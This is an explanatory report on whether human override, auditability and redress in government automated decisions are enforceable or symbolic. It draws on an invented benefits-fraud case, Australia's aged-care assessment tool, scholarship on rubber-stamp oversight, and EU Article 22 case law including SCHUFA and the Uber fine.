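# Human Override, Auditability and Redress in Government Decisions Made with AI: Telling Enforceable Safeguards from Symbolic Ones

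## The three safeguards and what makes them binding

Automated decision-making means using software to make all or part of a decision about a person. Governments use it to help decide who gets a benefit, a visa or bail, and whose claims to investigate for fraud. Some of the software is artificial intelligence, but much of it applies rules that an official could have written down. Three safeguards are supposed to keep such decisions answerable to the public. Human override is an official's power to reject or change what the system recommends or decides, or to stop the system. Auditability means that an outsider can use records to reconstruct and check how the system works and what it has decided. Redress means correcting a wrong decision and repairing the harm it did, through review, appeal, a court or compensation.

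An invented case shows what each safeguard has to do. Joan Pell receives a housing benefit. In March she changes jobs, and her old employer pays her last wages three weeks late, so the payroll data that reaches the benefits agency shows two employers paying her in April. Every month the agency uses a model it trained on past investigations to give each claim a fraud score from 0 to 100, and any claim that scores above 80 goes to a caseworker. Pell scores 87. The caseworker, who has sixty such files to clear that day, sees the number under a red banner and presses "confirm". This stops the payment, although Pell has done nothing wrong. The agency's letter tells her only that her benefit has ended after a review of her circumstances.

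### What it would take to put the case right

The caseworker had the power to reject the flag, but she may not have been able to use it. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, takes four conditions from a 2024 paper by Sterz and colleagues. The reviewer needs a means of intervening, the information to judge the output, real freedom to overrule it, and intentions that fit the job. For Pell's caseworker, the means is a "reject" button that keeps the payment running. The information is the two payroll entries with their dates, plus whatever raised the score, because she can't judge a score of 87 without knowing what produced it. She has less freedom if her manager queries every flag she rejects and none that she confirms. Her intentions are less likely to fit the job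 if the office measures her by files cleared. The EDPS also says the reviewer needs enough time. Sixty files in an eight-hour day leave eight minutes for each, which is probably less than one phone call to Pell's old employer would take.

To reconstruct a decision a year later, an auditor needs the payroll entries as they stood in April, the model version and threshold then in force, the score and the factors behind it, what the caseworker's screen showed, how long she had the file open, and what she decided and why. The law professor Angela Ferrari Zumbini, in *Automated Administrative Decisions and Due Process*, calls this traceability and likens such logs to the minutes and files of an ordinary procedure. But if late final wages raise everybody's score, an auditor can find the fault only by comparing thousands of files, along with what later turned out to be true of each. Ferrari Zumbini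 makes this point about the Dutch child benefits scandal, in which an algorithm unfairly flagged thousands of cases as fraud and only the overall pattern revealed the disproportionate effect on foreigners.

For Pell's appeal to give her effective redress, the agency must first tell her it believes she has an undeclared second job, so that she knows a payslip and a leaving date would answer it. Whoever hears the appeal must be able to examine the facts afresh and replace the original decision. If her payment stays stopped while she waits, she may lose her flat even if she wins. Afterwards, the agency must pay her the arrears. It must also correct the payroll record, or the same entry may get her flagged again in May.

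Each safeguard depends on the others. Without reasons for the decision, Pell can only guess what to contest in an appeal, and send bank statements in the hope that one of them is relevant. Without records of how staff use their power to override the system, no outsider can tell whether they weigh every flag, as the agency may claim, or just press "confirm" all day. Good logs don't help Pell unless someone who reads them can change the decision. Ferrari Zumbini describes the ability to contest a decision, and the transparency, reasons and supervision behind it, as "pieces of a single mosaic".

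### A real system with all three in dispute

Since November 2025, a program called the Integrated Assessment Tool has determined how much government-funded home care an older Australian receives. A trained assessor gathers information about the person's health and circumstances, and an algorithm uses it to assign a funding classification. Liao explains in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that assessors can change that information but not the resulting classification. Early guidance from the health department promised an override function, but the government removed it before launch.

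In October 2026 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, found that the department had administered the system unreasonably. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), the Ombudsman's findings touched every safeguard:

- On override, the law gives assessors no authority to replace a result, even one that they judge clinically inappropriate.
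- On auditability, the public information did not adequately explain how inputs produce results, and the Ombudsman called the tool a "technological black box". The department had published details of the classification algorithm on 6 October, but the Ombudsman could not yet tell whether outside experts could use them to reproduce an assessment.
- On redress, the department had not complied with a recommendation, dating from an earlier scandal, that people affected by automated decisions should have a clear way to seek review.

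Liao counts 989 requests for review since the tool became mandatory, against 170 in the whole previous financial year under the old system. By early June the department had affirmed 92 decisions and varied or set aside 132, so 59 per cent of these 224 decisions changed. Another 317 requests were withdrawn or had no legal standing. The tool's error rate can't be inferred from these figures, because people who ask for a review are not a random sample. The Ombudsman did not test the clinical results either. The counts also don't show how a reviewer changes a result that an assessor is not allowed to change, though it is probably by correcting the inputs.

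On 2 July 2026 the Senate passed an opposition bill to restore human oversight, with only the governing Labor party opposed (The Weekly SOURCE, 2026). The minister promised a narrower arrangement that would let the official who signs off an assessment escalate a case to the head of the department. EconoTimes reports that a review route for exceptional circumstances is expected to start in January 2027.

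### Who decides, the official or the software

Under full automation, the system makes the decision by itself. Under decision support, it contributes something, such as a score, a summary or a recommendation, and an official decides. Pell's case is decision support. *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2024), a consultation paper from the Australian Attorney-General's Department, lists several arrangements between the two. In one, a computer only extracts data for a person to assess. In another, a computer recommends a decision and the official signs it without significant analysis, which is roughly what happened to Pell.

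Some legal rights cover only decisions that software makes alone, which gives agencies a reason to keep a person in the process who adds very little. The scholar Ben Green has argued that rules requiring human oversight can give flawed systems unearned legitimacy. To counter this, the EDPS proposes that agencies should by default treat a system as operating on its own when officials rely heavily on its recommendations.

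The official whom the law names as the decision-maker may not be the one who decides. Australian statutes typically treat an automated decision as made by a minister or senior official, according to the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Automated decision making* (2026), which is guidance for people who instruct the drafters of bills. That official may never have seen the file. In aged care, human delegates "decide" each classification but must use the methods that the rules prescribe, according to an internal email in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026). The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports that Senator David Pocock asked a Senate inquiry what purpose the assessors then served.

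### Fixed rules and learned models

Decision software varies in how it works as well as in how much of the decision it makes. A system of fixed rules follows if-then instructions that people wrote in advance. The Attorney-General's Department gives the example of a program that approves a payment once documents show the applicant is over 18. A learned model infers patterns from past data. The department's example is a program that uses earlier rulings on what counts as a charitable purpose to predict whether a new application would qualify.

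Suppose Pell's agency had used a rule that flagged anyone with two employers in the same month. Anyone who read the rule could see that it would flag people who change jobs, and a programmer could fix it in an afternoon. But Pell's score of 87 came from a model that may combine dozens of weak signals, and the department warns that even the programmers of such models may be unable to explain a particular result.

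Many of the best-known public cases involved simple rules or formulas rather than AI. Robodebt, the Australian scheme that wrongly pursued welfare recipients for debts between 2016 and 2019, compared tax-office income data with what people had reported to the benefits agency and sent notices where the figures differed. The formula that cut about 40 per cent of English students' predicted exam grades in 2020 relied on their schools' past results. Australia's national audit office (ANAO) also describes the aged-care tool as a "rules-based algorithm" in *Aged care single assessment system*. Rules are easy to inspect only if someone publishes them, and the Ombudsman could call this tool a black box because outsiders could not follow it. Most automated decision-making in the Australian federal government is of this simple kind, according to the Attorney-General's Department, so a definition of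 the problem that covered only AI would leave most of it out.

Canada's federal rules avoid that gap by basing coverage on what the software does. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers any system that replaces or assists an official's judgment, from fixed rules to generative AI. This includes a system that produces scores about a client, but not a program that only applies a clear legal age limit.

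### Who can enforce the duty

Suppose the agency in Pell's case has a duty to have a human check every fraud flag properly. How much that duty helps her depends partly on where it is written down.

| Where the duty appears | Who can enforce it against the agency | What Pell can do |
|---|---|---|
| Statute, or regulations under it | A court, or a regulator with legal powers | Seek an order that binds the agency |
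| Internal government directive | The central body that issued it | Report a breach and leave the response to that body |
| Guideline | Nobody, though an ombudsman may criticise a departure from it | Complain, and perhaps obtain a recommendation |
| Voluntary code | Nobody outside the body that adopted it | Remind the agency of its promise |

A French statute requires agencies to state explicitly when a decision rests on algorithmic processing, and Ferrari Zumbini reports that a court will treat a decision without that statement as void. Courts can go further than voiding single decisions. In January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria struck down regulations behind a South African social grant that people could apply for only online, according to Wits University's *Human rights implications of using algorithms for social grants* (2026). Binding law can be slow, however. A think tank and a civil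 society movement had to bring the case, and the ruling came more than four years after the grant began. The government's appeal was still awaiting a hearing as of August 2026, according to legal scholar Mark Gaffley in Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026).

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* is a fairly exacting order that the Canadian government gives itself. It sorts systems into four levels of impact. At the higher levels, a human must make the final decision, and anyone who loses a benefit must receive a meaningful explanation. The government also keeps the right to test a contractor's software and to let outside parties audit it. But the Treasury Board, which is part of the same government, chooses the consequences of a breach. An internal board grants exceptions, and the directive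 does not cover the Canada Revenue Agency. The directive requires departments to tell people about any recourse they already have, but does not create new ways to appeal.

Guidelines and voluntary codes are both voluntary principles, which no court or regulator can enforce. A guideline is advice from a body with some standing in the field, such as the Commonwealth Ombudsman's guide to good practice in automated decisions. A voluntary code is a set of commitments that an organisation adopts for itself. Publishing a standard gives critics something to measure an agency against, but the agency can still decline to act. When the Ombudsman recommended a law to let aged-care officials substitute their own decision, the department "noted" the recommendation. Such commitments can also lapse with a change of government. Under President Biden, the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*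 recommended human review of high-impact automated decisions. Ferrari Zumbini describes how the Trump administration then cut back human oversight in the name of efficiency.

In 2023 the royal commission into Robodebt recommended that Australia consider a consistent legal framework for automation, with a clear path to review and business rules open to independent experts. It also recommended considering a body to monitor and audit the systems. Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* proposed such a framework because, as Chaney pointed out, none yet existed. The government has assigned its Attorney-General to develop one, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*.

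Putting a duty in a stronger legal instrument, such as a statute, does not guarantee protection. Legal force is how far a duty binds, and it depends on whether the duty is obligatory, how precise it is, and whether an independent body can enforce it. A duty can meet one of these conditions without meeting the others. Canada's directive is precise about when a human must decide, but no independent body enforces it. Italy's 2025 law on AI makes the human official solely responsible for the decision, but that wording alone does not establish how thorough the official's review must be. The Attorney-General's Department found 46 Australian laws that authorise automated decisions, and some of them contain no safeguards. In aged care, the binding rules do not allow a human override. China has a statute that lets people reject fully automated decisions and requires public authorities to be open about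 them, but Ferrari Zumbini knows of no citizen who has obtained information about a public authority's algorithm through the courts.

A symbolic safeguard exists in form but does not change decisions or outcomes. A substantive safeguard demonstrably catches errors, exposes them or gets them corrected. That is a demanding standard, because a caseworker who confirms every flag may be careless or may have had a run of accurate flags. Nobody can tell which until somebody checks her against files like Pell's, where the flag is known to be wrong. Many safeguards will be neither proven nor discredited because no one has tested them.

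Does a given safeguard work when the caseworker's file is wrong? And how much should a safeguard's legal force count in ranking countries by how well they govern AI, given that a binding duty can go unused and officials sometimes keep unenforceable promises?

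## Theories of why a safeguard becomes a formality

Pell's caseworker could have rejected the flag, but she pressed "confirm". Several scholars look for the explanation of such mistakes in how agencies set up the reviewer's job and in what courts and lawmakers accept as proof that someone is doing it. Perhaps, though, this caseworker was careless and a colleague would have caught the mistake.

### Green's case against human oversight

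*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 documents on how people should oversee government algorithms. They include 23 laws and bills, eight pieces of guidance, and ten documents about risk-scoring tools in American criminal justice and child welfare.

Twenty of the documents restrict decisions that software makes alone. The best known is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. Such a rule doesn't protect Pell, because a caseworker pressed a button and so the software didn't make the decision alone. Twelve of these laws and bills also let people ask for a human to review an automated decision. Green points out that this review happens after the harm and helps only people who know to ask for it.

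Fourteen documents stress that officials keep their discretion, as Pell's caseworker did. Green reads the experiments as showing that people are bad at telling when an algorithm is wrong, so their overrides tend to make decisions worse. The remaining seven documents call for "meaningful" oversight, which seems to mean that the reviewer can disagree with the system, understands it, and weighs everything relevant herself. None defines the word precisely. Green also cites studies in which explanations of an algorithm's advice led people to trust it more even when it was wrong.

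Green also argues that oversight does harm by making a flawed system look acceptable. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let sentencing judges consult COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores a defendant's risk of rearrest, provided that they used their own discretion. It upheld the sentence under appeal on the grounds that the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that scores can improve sentencing only if they change some sentences, so judges have no reason to consult scores that may never change one. The court had doubts about the tool's accuracy and fairness, but it left individual judges to deal with them.

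Many experiments support the claim about people's abilities, though Green reports an exception: child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their tool's errors. There is less evidence that human oversight legitimizes the tools. Green shows that courts and agencies point to oversight when they defend them, but it is much harder to show that they would have dropped the tools without it. The Wisconsin court, for example, might have found another reason to allow COMPAS. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) repeats the charge and likens the practice to greenwashing, but its evidence is mostly about the language of "humans in the loop", so it doesn't settle what agencies would have done without oversight.

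### How the rubber stamp survives

Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, calls a system "quasi-automated" when it includes a human only to rubber-stamp the software's decisions. Wagner's closest example to a benefits office is a border police officer who receives tips from software that analyses passenger records. The officer may in theory ignore a tip, but Wagner thinks this hardly ever happens, partly because the police use each search to test the software, so even a fruitless search is useful to them. The officer is then personally liable for a search that the software prompted. Wagner later told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the human in such arrangements may look for three to five seconds (testimony on openparliament.ca).

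Wagner lists seven things to look at:

- how much time the reviewer has
- how well qualified she is
- how much liability she carries
- what support she gets
- whether she must adapt to the system or it was designed to serve her
- whether she sees all the relevant information
- whether she has the authority to change decisions and regularly does so

Pell's caseworker has eight minutes, far more than three seconds, but she can't see what raised the score, and the software fills her queue. Her review probably falls somewhere between meaningful oversight and a formality. Wagner would apply the rules for full automation to quasi-automated systems as well, which would remove one legal reason for keeping a person there just to approve the software's output.

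Green and Wagner disagree about the last item on that list. Wagner treats rare disagreement with the system as a sign that the human lacks real power. Green answers that if officials must keep correcting a system, the agency should improve it or stop using it. Suppose that 95 of every 100 fraud flags are right. A caseworker who made no mistakes would reject five, a rate close to that of a caseworker who rejects none. A caseworker who rejected five correct flags by mistake would have the same rejection rate as the one who made no mistakes.

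In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares the position of a caseworker blamed for a mistake to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame for a system she barely controlled, and so protects the technology's reputation. Elish's main example is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which newspapers blamed on human error. The operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor because they thought too much water was flowing. But the control room had no direct gauge for the water level in the steam generator tank, and the tank from which they had to infer it stayed full throughout. Managers had also tolerated a recurring pipe blockage for weeks.

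Green describes a similar case in government. Detroit police arrested a Black man based on a wrong facial recognition match. The police chief had himself put the system's error rate at 96 per cent, but he blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the detective and the commanding officer were disciplined.

If Pell lost her flat and a newspaper reported it, the agency's log would show the caseworker's name beside the word "confirm", but not who set the threshold at 80 or the daily workload at sixty files. The caseworker might not feel responsible. In an experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), overseers who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to a drone crash, than those who had a choice.

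Elish notes that the operator does not always get the blame. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, which its operators could detect only when patients felt pain. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first one, and by then months of inquiry had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. Errors in benefit systems also tend to surface slowly, across thousands of files, so the agency may well be blamed, or nobody. The caseworker is most at risk of blame when a single shocking case becomes public quickly.

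Neither Wagner nor Elish fully explains why an agency that means well would create such a job. A 1992 article on American civil rights law by the sociologist Lauren Edelman, summarised in Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law*, offers an answer. Congress outlawed discrimination at work without clearly defining it, so employers had to decide what compliance meant and how to measure it. Edelman called the results symbolic structures, which an organisation can point to as evidence that it takes the law seriously.

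Suppose a statute requires "meaningful human review" of fraud flags. The agency's lawyers want something they can show a judge, so they set up a Review Unit, give its staff an hour's training, and add a box to the screen that reads "I have considered all relevant information". A year later, a regulator asks for proof of review and receives records of ten thousand ticked boxes, and everyone involved may sincerely believe that the agency complies.

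The remedy depends on which of these accounts is right. Wagner told the Canadian committee that organisations add the human to evade regulation. If so, closing the loophole should help. If Edelman is right, a new duty worded just as vaguely will produce another formality. A Review Unit could also become useful in time, if its staff take reviewing seriously and have the standing to argue with managers.

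### Whether better design can rescue the reviewer

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz and colleagues, 2024) defines a person's oversight of a system as effective if and only if she has the power, understanding, self-control and intentions that the job needs. The EDPS borrowed these four conditions. Self-control includes keeping her attention on the task. Because she needs all four, an agency can't make up for an unexplained score of 87 by giving her more power to reject it. The definition doesn't specify how much understanding or power is enough, since that varies with the setting and has to be worked out case by case.

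*The Flaws of Policies* and the definition are compatible, since Green could accept every condition and still say that agencies can't meet them. One reply is that agencies can meet them if they design the job around the person. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds ideas from research on work design to the four conditions. Designers can give a reviewer motivating work in which she can see that her contribution counts, though they can't stop her from having bad intentions. Green also says it is an open question how good oversight can become, and he mentions one promising technique, which is to ask people for a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's. Pell's caseworker would then look at the payroll entries before seeing the 87.

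Green's deeper objection is that agencies adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff do, and then ask the same staff to check its predictions. Training seems unlikely to fix that.

The objection is much weaker, though, when the reviewer can get information the model lacks. The caseworker will never predict better than a model trained on years of investigations, but she can phone Pell's old employer and ask when Pell left.

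A reviewer who meets the conditions in her first month may not meet them in her second year. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that long use of automated systems erodes the skills needed to check them. They focus on AI agents, which carry out many steps with little human direction, and say that users who are repeatedly asked for approval eventually stop paying attention to what they approve. Their remedies include rotating staff, training them to notice fatigue, building pauses into the software, and keeping people in practice at the underlying work. All of these take staff time, so an agency that bought the software to save staff time has a reason to skimp on them.

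### When checking means doing the work again

Agencies can now use general-purpose AI, meaning large language models that will attempt any task described in words, as well as tools that produce a single number, such as a fraud score. In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, Relins and Birks (2026) argue from the case of policing that human review is incoherent for many of the tasks proposed for general-purpose AI. They say that someone reviewing a risk score does a different job from the tool, because she adds context it lacks, and that she knows roughly how often it errs.

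Suppose instead that Pell's agency has a language model condense her file into a page of fluent prose, and the page leaves out the date she left her old job. The caseworker can't spot the omission without reading the file, which is the work the agency wanted to avoid. Relins and Birks conclude that agencies can't have both the full time saving and real oversight. They want police forces to pause operational use of these models until researchers have developed ways to evaluate them on specific police tasks and have results.

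This argument is convincing about omissions but less so about outputs that are easier to check than to produce. If the model searches four hundred pages of records and returns the one with Pell's leaving date, the caseworker can confirm it in seconds. She can also check a sum, or compare a quotation with its source. But if the model reports that no such page exists, she has to read all four hundred to confirm it. An agency that wants to know how often its summaries mislead can have staff redo a random sample in full, though this doesn't help a claimant whose file falls outside the sample. Relins and Birks give a fair reason for caution about easy checks. They cite tests in which AI-written programs passed automatic checks and were still frequently unfit for use, so passing a check shows only that the output is sound in the respects checked.

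They may also be too optimistic about people's ability to oversee scores. They call oversight of narrow, purpose-built tools workable, but much of the evidence Green collected is about people failing to oversee tools of that kind.

### Green's alternative: evidence first, then a vote

Green proposes that agencies should have to justify a system in two stages before adopting it, rather than let the software run without a human or give up algorithms altogether.

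In the first stage, the agency writes a report, in which it must first show that the proposed use does not cross a "red line", such as predictive policing, which some scholars and communities think no amount of accuracy can justify. It must then consider how much the decision depends on individual judgment, and how far open, rigorous testing on the task supports trusting the algorithm. People should decide alone when judgment matters greatly and the algorithm is untrustworthy. The agency can rely mainly on the algorithm when it is trustworthy and judgment matters little. In mixed cases, people should decide by default, using the algorithm only if research shows that it improves their decisions.

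The agency must also have evidence that people can oversee the system. Green suggests laboratory experiments, first with members of the public and then with practitioners, and a plan to monitor what happens after launch. Pell's agency would have to test caseworkers on files with known answers, including some that were wrongly flagged, at the pace of a normal working day.

In the second stage, the report goes to the public or an elected body, and the agency can't use the system until it is approved. Green's model for cities is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires departments to publish a report on any surveillance technology and get the city council's consent after a discussion at an open meeting. His model for state and federal agencies is the notice-and-comment procedure, in which an agency publishes a proposed rule, takes comments and explains how the final rule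 responds to them. Courts often check whether the agency has responded to the comments.

A city councillor probably couldn't judge the statistics in such a report, but could understand that caseworkers caught 31 of 100 planted errors and ask what the agency intends to do about the other 69. Judging whether the planted files resembled real ones is harder, and for that the council needs an expert who doesn't work for the agency. In the aged-care dispute, Australian senators didn't need to understand the classification algorithm to vote on whether a person should be able to overrule it.

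Edelman's account suggests that, because the agency writes the report, it could treat "supported by empirical evidence" as a template heading to fill with a paragraph from the vendor. People in Pell's position seldom have time to read a consultation paper and comment on it, and Green concedes that robust public participation remains an open challenge. A majority may also accept a harsh fraud system that it never expects to face. Red lines would help with the worst cases, if people can agree on where to draw them. The best argument for Green's scheme is that it would force agencies to run tests they now have little reason to run, whether or not the vote that follows is wise.

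### What makes a duty enforceable

The scheme would also need legal force. This idea draws heavily on *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000), which describes international rules by their obligation, precision and delegation. Delegation, the part that involves an independent body, gives third parties authority under the rule, for instance to settle disputes about it.

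The difference is easy to see in four versions of one duty:

| Wording | What it adds |
|---|---|
| "Staff should review fraud flags with care." | Nothing binding |
| "Staff must review fraud flags meaningfully." | Obligation |
| "Staff must ask the claimant about the discrepancy, and record the answer, before stopping a payment." | Precision |
| The same, plus: "A tribunal shall restore any payment stopped without this step." | Delegation |

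The second version invites box-ticking. The third would have saved Pell's payment if someone had listened to her answer. But staff can satisfy an exact rule mechanically, for example by sending a question on Friday evening and recording "no reply" on Monday. The tribunal in the fourth version helps only if it can examine whether the claimant had a real chance to answer.

Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, describe the advantages of precise, binding rules with an outside enforcer, but find that states, firms and activists often prefer softer rules. For decisions made with AI, the best argument for voluntary norms starts with speed. An agency can change its guidance the month it changes its model, while a bill may take years. Nobody yet knows how many minutes a proper check of a fraud flag takes, and an initial guess of fifteen is easier to revise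 in a guideline than in a statute.

Voluntary norms can also turn into law. In 2019 an expert group advising the European Commission put human agency and oversight first among the seven requirements in its ethics guidelines. The EU AI Act now requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems, meaning those in listed sensitive uses. This sequence is only partly encouraging, because an untested assumption can pass from a guideline into a statute as easily as a good idea can. Green notes that the expert group left out red lines and relied on human oversight instead. Green also notes that the Commission called oversight "strictly necessary" in its proposed Act, while policies of this kind took its effectiveness for granted. The argument from learning therefore depends on someone collecting results before the norm becomes law, which a voluntary norm does not require anyone to do.

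### Collective control

A caseworker sees one file at a time, and a tribunal usually does too. Parliaments, audit offices and ombudsmen can examine the whole system and question the people who chose the threshold.

Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, ask what the public needs in order to challenge decisions about AI, rather than merely be consulted on them. Drawing on democratic theory, they argue that people need to be able to organise, that power needs to be divided, and that people need information from a source other than the body they are challenging. Cohen and Suzor write mainly about companies, but these conditions apply fairly well to a benefits agency.

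Pell can learn almost nothing from her one letter. A tenants' association with forty such letters might notice that all forty people had just changed jobs. To prove the pattern, the association would need figures that the agency hadn't selected for it, and then somebody outside the agency with the power to act on them. Cohen and Suzor warn that organising takes money and time, and that the people running a consultation can narrow its agenda until nothing contentious is left. They also point out that a majority may not recognise a threat that falls mainly on a marginalised group, which is a reason to keep courts and ombudsmen open to people who were outvoted.

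The audit office, the Ombudsman and the Senate have all looked at Australia's aged-care tool, yet as of October 2026 assessors still could not replace a result. Collective control is also slow. An audit that exposed the flaw in Pell's fraud score might spare thousands of later claimants, but it would probably come too late to save her flat. For that, she still depends on a caseworker who has time to pick up the phone.

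## What laws and courts require of the human reviewer

Suppose Joan Pell's benefits agency is in an EU country. The EU has a rule against decisions by software alone, and her caseworker's click seems to put her case outside it. Regulators and the EU's highest court read the rule more broadly, but they have not settled how far it applies in offices where people do handle the files.

### Article 22 step by step

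Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. In *Case C‑634/21* (2023), which concerned the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) set out three conditions: there must be a decision, it must be based solely on automated processing, and its effects must be serious. Losing a housing benefit clearly meets the last condition. The CJEU also held that Article 22 is a prohibition that an organisation can break even if nobody invokes it, which matters to Pell, whose letter never mentioned a score.

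The article covers any automated processing, so it can apply to a formula that an official wrote by hand as well as to a learned model. Police and criminal courts are outside the GDPR, but a separate EU directive sets a similar rule for them.

Software may decide alone if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it. Pell has no contract with the agency, and her consent would mean little because she needs the money for rent. Whether a government may let software decide alone therefore depends almost entirely on national law. The GDPR's preamble gives monitoring fraud and tax evasion as an example of what a law may authorise, so a parliament could let Pell's agency stop payments automatically.

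Such a law must contain safeguards. Article 22 gives a person the right to have a human intervene, to give their point of view and to contest the decision, but only when the decision is based on contract or consent. It requires national laws to include only "suitable measures", which a government could interpret loosely. The CJEU largely closed this gap in the SCHUFA judgment by holding that these measures must include at least the same three rights. The law must also oblige the agency to use appropriate statistical methods, minimise errors and prevent discrimination. Decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin, are subject to tighter limits. So Pell could demand that a human intervene even under an authorising statute, but only after the decision was made, which is Green's complaint about such rights.

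The word "solely" is a weak point, and the EU's data protection authorities dealt with it in guidelines finalised in 2018. Under these guidelines, an organisation can't escape the article by fabricating human involvement. If an employee routinely applies the software's output without influencing the result, the decision is still solely automated. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

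Pell's caseworker had the authority, but she probably didn't consider all the relevant data, because she acted on a number under a red banner. One can therefore fairly argue that the software decided alone. But the guidelines don't bind courts, and they don't specify how many flags an office must confirm without reading before the practice counts as routine. The Dutch regulator has since issued more detailed guidance on what makes an intervention meaningful.

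### When the score is already the decision

The SCHUFA case began when a lender turned down a woman, identified in the judgment as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. The company predicts whether people will repay by comparing them with others who share their characteristics. OQ asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held on her and to erase some that she said was incorrect. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

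The CJEU rejected SCHUFA's argument, under which its software had decided nothing and the lender could point to an employee who had. The court held that "decision" is a broad term that can include the result of a calculation, and nobody disputed that the calculation was automated. On the seriousness of the effect, it relied on the referring German court's finding that banks refused loans to consumers with low scores "in almost all cases". So where a lender "draws strongly" on the score, producing the score is itself a decision under Article 22.

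The CJEU also reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, OQ could not find out how the system had scored her. SCHUFA would have no duty to tell her, and the bank would generally not have the information.

According to Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for legal commentary, treating the score as a decision was the least certain of these steps, and the CJEU settled the point by relying on the German court's description of what lenders do. The ruling therefore depends on evidence about practice. If Pell's agency stops payment on 97 of every 100 claims that score above 80, her lawyer can argue that the score determines the outcome, but the argument is much weaker if the agency stops 40.

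This test has the same problem as Wagner's idea that rare disagreement reveals a powerless reviewer. When nearly all the flags are right, a diligent office will rarely reject one, just like a careless office. Under the SCHUFA reasoning, both offices might count as automated. The diligent office would then have the burden of needing a statute to authorise what it does, but its claimants would gain the right to contest a score that in practice decides their cases.

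Unlike SCHUFA, Pell's agency both calculates the score and makes the decision, so it can't send her to another organisation for an explanation. A government lawyer could argue that the loophole that worried the CJEU requires two organisations. Pell's lawyer could answer that a single agency can just as easily split the work between a data team that "only supplies information" and caseworkers who can't say where the score came from.

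### The dispute over Dutch tax returns

The Dutch tax authority uses software to select returns for its staff to examine. After the SCHUFA judgment, the Netherlands had to consider whether the selection is already a decision about the taxpayer.

The case for leaving these tools outside Article 22 is that selecting a return for examination doesn't change the taxpayer's bill. An inspector still reads the return and may well accept most of the returns the software selects, whereas the banks in the SCHUFA case refused almost everyone with a low score. A tax authority also can't examine every return by hand, so it has to select some. The case for applying Article 22 is that an examination takes up the taxpayer's time and can delay a refund. The inspector also knows that the software flagged the return as suspicious, which probably affects how she reads it. In 2024 the Dutch data protection authority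 advised that automated selection can fall under Article 22.

The Dutch act that implements the GDPR uses the exception for national legislation. It lets public bodies automate decisions when a legal obligation or public task makes this necessary, but not when the decision rests on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person. If selecting a taxpayer by a risk profile counts as a decision, this general exception doesn't cover it, and the government needs a specific law. Parliament would then have to debate the tool, which is fairly close to what Green wants.

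It seems most sensible to look at what happens to people after they are flagged. A letter asking for a receipt hardly affects anyone as seriously as losing a loan, but a six-month freeze on a refund might. Pell's flag stopped her rent money with one click, so she has a much better claim to Article 22's protection than a taxpayer who had to find a receipt.

### A fine of €825 million on a private company

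In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, mainly for breaking Article 22. The case concerned a private company and its drivers, but Article 22 also binds tax offices and benefits agencies, so the case is a rare test of whether anybody can enforce it.

The case started in 2020, when a French human rights association complained to the French regulator on behalf of more than 170 drivers. It passed to the Dutch authority because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. According to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a notice from the EDPB, the board of EU data protection regulators, the events took place between 2018 and 2022. Uber's systems automatically suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated their accounts if the ratings stayed low. The authority also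 found that Uber had told drivers too little about these decisions. Uber has since stopped the violations.

Uber has appealed the decision, and as of October 2026 no court had given a final ruling. *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, a Reuters report by Sterling, notes that big European fines often shrink or disappear on appeal. It describes suspensions of drivers whose routes looked needlessly long, or who seemed to accept trips they didn't mean to complete. Uber answers that these suspensions were usually brief, and that it has never automated a permanent deactivation. If a person did make every permanent decision, the more serious half of the case fails. Uber also calls the fine disproportionate, because in 2021 it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings. That number covers a single year and leaves out the fraud suspensions, so it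 doesn't measure how many people the practice affected.

The regulator had a relatively easy case to make because it didn't have to judge whether a reviewer had looked properly, as it would in Pell's case. The CNIL, the French regulator, worked with the Dutch one throughout, and its notice *Automated decisions* (2026) attributes the finding to the "complete absence of human intervention". A company that wants to keep costs down may conclude from the decision that it only needs somebody to press "confirm".

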